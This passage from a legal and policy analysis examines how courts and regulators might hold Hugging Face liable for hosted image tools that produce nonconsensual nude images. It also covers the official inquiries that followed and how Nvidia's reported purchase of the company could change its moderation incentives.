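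A court could compare a host with other hosts, but American courts have long refused to excuse a company just because it did what its industry usually does. Bouchaud and Semenzin found so few filters on popular Spaces that a host with none might seem careful enough if common practice were the only test. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about with working radios. Few tugs carried them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

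Comparing costs and benefits is a better test, but the result depends on which costs the court counts. The filter costs the host 1 and prevents 8 in harm. If it also blocks 2% of the editor's lawful uses, users lose about 2, so the total cost is 3 and the filter is still worthwhile. If it blocks 10%, the total cost is 11 and the host shouldn't install it. A judge who counted only the host's cost would require the filter in both cases.

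Uncertainty about how courts will judge its care can also lead a host to remove a product. With the filter in place, the editor earns the host 1 and still causes a harm of 2. If the host thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will call it careless anyway, it expects to pay 0.4, less than the editor earns, and keeps the editor. If it puts the chance above 50%, it expects to pay more than 1 and removes the editor. A vague care rule can therefore have nearly the same effect as strict liability, even if courts would have treated the host fairly.

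Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by specifying the required precautions in law. For instance, a host that serves image editors might count as careful if it tests the most popular ones every month, requires a filter on any that fail, and answers complaints within two days. A host that only stores files might have to read each model's page and block exact copies of models it has already banned. Hosts would know what to do, but some would do nothing more, and the list would need frequent updates as models changed.

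Even a clear standard fails if victims can't prove where a picture came from. If one victim in five can trace it to the host, the host can expect to pay 2 in damages for skipping the filter, so it still pays 1 for the filter. If only one in 20 can, the expected damages fall to 0.5 and the host saves money by skipping the filter. Larger awards would restore the incentive, and so would fines from a regulator who can inspect the host's records. The difficulty of tracing pictures is a strong reason not to rely on private lawsuits alone.

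A ban on undressing apps that is drafted too broadly might lead a cautious host to remove tools for fashion photography and swimwear as well. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology. In *nudify*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, Masnick condemns undressing apps but calls the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Masnick and Moody explain in *nudification* that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even to images made with consent. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the law. In September 2026 a judge ruled against xAI because it had waited almost three months to sue, which leaves the free speech argument open.

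### Official questions since July 2026

No court has yet tested these rules on Hugging Face's Spaces, so public pressure has come mainly from politicians and regulators. Senator Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue two days after AI Forensics published its study. She wanted answers by August 20. The committee announced the letter in *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*.

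Several of Hassan's questions would matter in a lawsuit, although she didn't frame them that way. According to the letter for the Joint Economic Committee, she asked how a person can notify Hugging Face that one of its tools produced a fake intimate image of them. Under a rule of liability after notice, the answer would show whether victims had a realistic way to give notice. She also asked how the company had dealt with prompts that broke its policies, whether it had filters, and whether it had extra safeguards against sexual content involving minors. Those answers would help show whether the company had taken reasonable care.

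Hugging Face was asked to describe its own role in preventing misuse and the roles of the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service. A clear answer would be valuable because it would commit the company to a position on who is responsible for what and make it harder to blame somebody else later.

Neither Hugging Face nor the committee appears to have published a reply, though the company may have answered privately. A letter from the committee's senior minority member doesn't compel a response, so its effect is limited without a subpoena or a hearing.

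Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Pharos is the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content, so a referral there could lead to a criminal investigation. Arcom regulates broadcasting and online platforms, and enforces the Digital Services Act against companies whose main EU establishment is in France. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but whether Arcom would take the lead depends on the company's legal structure.

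The Commission was already examining the findings in July, but nobody appears to have announced formal proceedings against Hugging Face in response to any of the three referrals. The EU's ban on undressing systems, which Euronews' *L'UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026) calls a first step, now gives regulators another basis for acting if they decide it covers hosts.

It is also hard to tell what Hugging Face has changed. The company doesn't seem to have published a timetable or list of measures for closing the gap in safeguards that it acknowledged. It changed its terms after pressure from Australia's regulator, but that doesn't show that it acted on the American or French concerns. There is no public count of the Spaces it has tested, restricted or removed since July. It didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked about cyberattack models in November, which suggests that it still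 doesn't routinely explain its decisions.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, five weeks after Hassan's letter, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would fund shares to encourage employees to stay, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

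Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December. Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027 and still needs regulators' approval. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of October 29, the department had not tried to block the deal or publicly issued a "second request", a formal demand for documents that would lengthen the review.

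Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that developers will remain free to choose their cloud services and chips, without needing Nvidia's processors to build on the site or deploy models through it. These promises concern competition and leave open whether Hugging Face will screen uploads, filter Spaces or keep hosting uncensored models. Huang also writes that Nvidia can help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but he gives no budget or date. He made these commitments in a blog post, which is easier to abandon than a legal commitment. The Justice Department could seek a binding version of the promises as a condition of the deal, but conditions designed to protect competitors wouldn't necessarily protect victims of deepfakes.

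*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia therefore probably expects most of the value to come from something other than that revenue. When more people run models, demand for chips rises, and many of those chips will be Nvidia's even if nobody is required to use its hardware. This gives Nvidia a reason to keep as many models as possible online and easy to run. Filters and identity checks that put users off would lose Nvidia some chip sales.

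The same interest could also make Hugging Face more willing to pay for safeguards. Suppose the useful image editor brings Nvidia 3 units in chip sales on top of Hugging Face's 2. Under strict liability, the combined company could pay 1 for the filter and 2 for the remaining harm and still earn 2, so it would keep an editor that an independent host would remove. Under immunity, the abusive add-on might also bring in 3 more units, giving the company another reason to leave it up. But if the scandal cost Nvidia 6 units in lost business, the company would take the add-on down without any legal threat. A large company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments has far more business to lose than a model repository.

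Nvidia probably gains little from a few abusive add-ons, since they lead to hardly any chip sales. It gains much more from general-purpose image editors and capable uncensored language models. The conflict of interest is therefore more likely to affect decisions about filters and access for popular models than decisions about files advertising nude pictures of a named actress.

Moderation could also become a way to harm competitors. Nvidia has put more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face, and Stan reports that it is in talks to take over or invest more in Reflection AI, another maker of open models. Nvidia could demand longer safety checks from rival developers or rank their models lower, and present either as caution. Fear of being accused of this might also make staff slow to remove a rival's harmful model. Publishing the rules, applying the same tests to Nvidia's own uploads and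 allowing outside appeals would help with both problems.

Nvidia's wealth might not be available to compensate victims. A parent company generally doesn't have to pay damages awarded against its subsidiary, so Nvidia's liability would depend largely on how it runs Hugging Face and who makes the moderation decisions. But Nvidia's ownership would make it much harder for Hugging Face to argue that it can't afford to test its most popular image editors.
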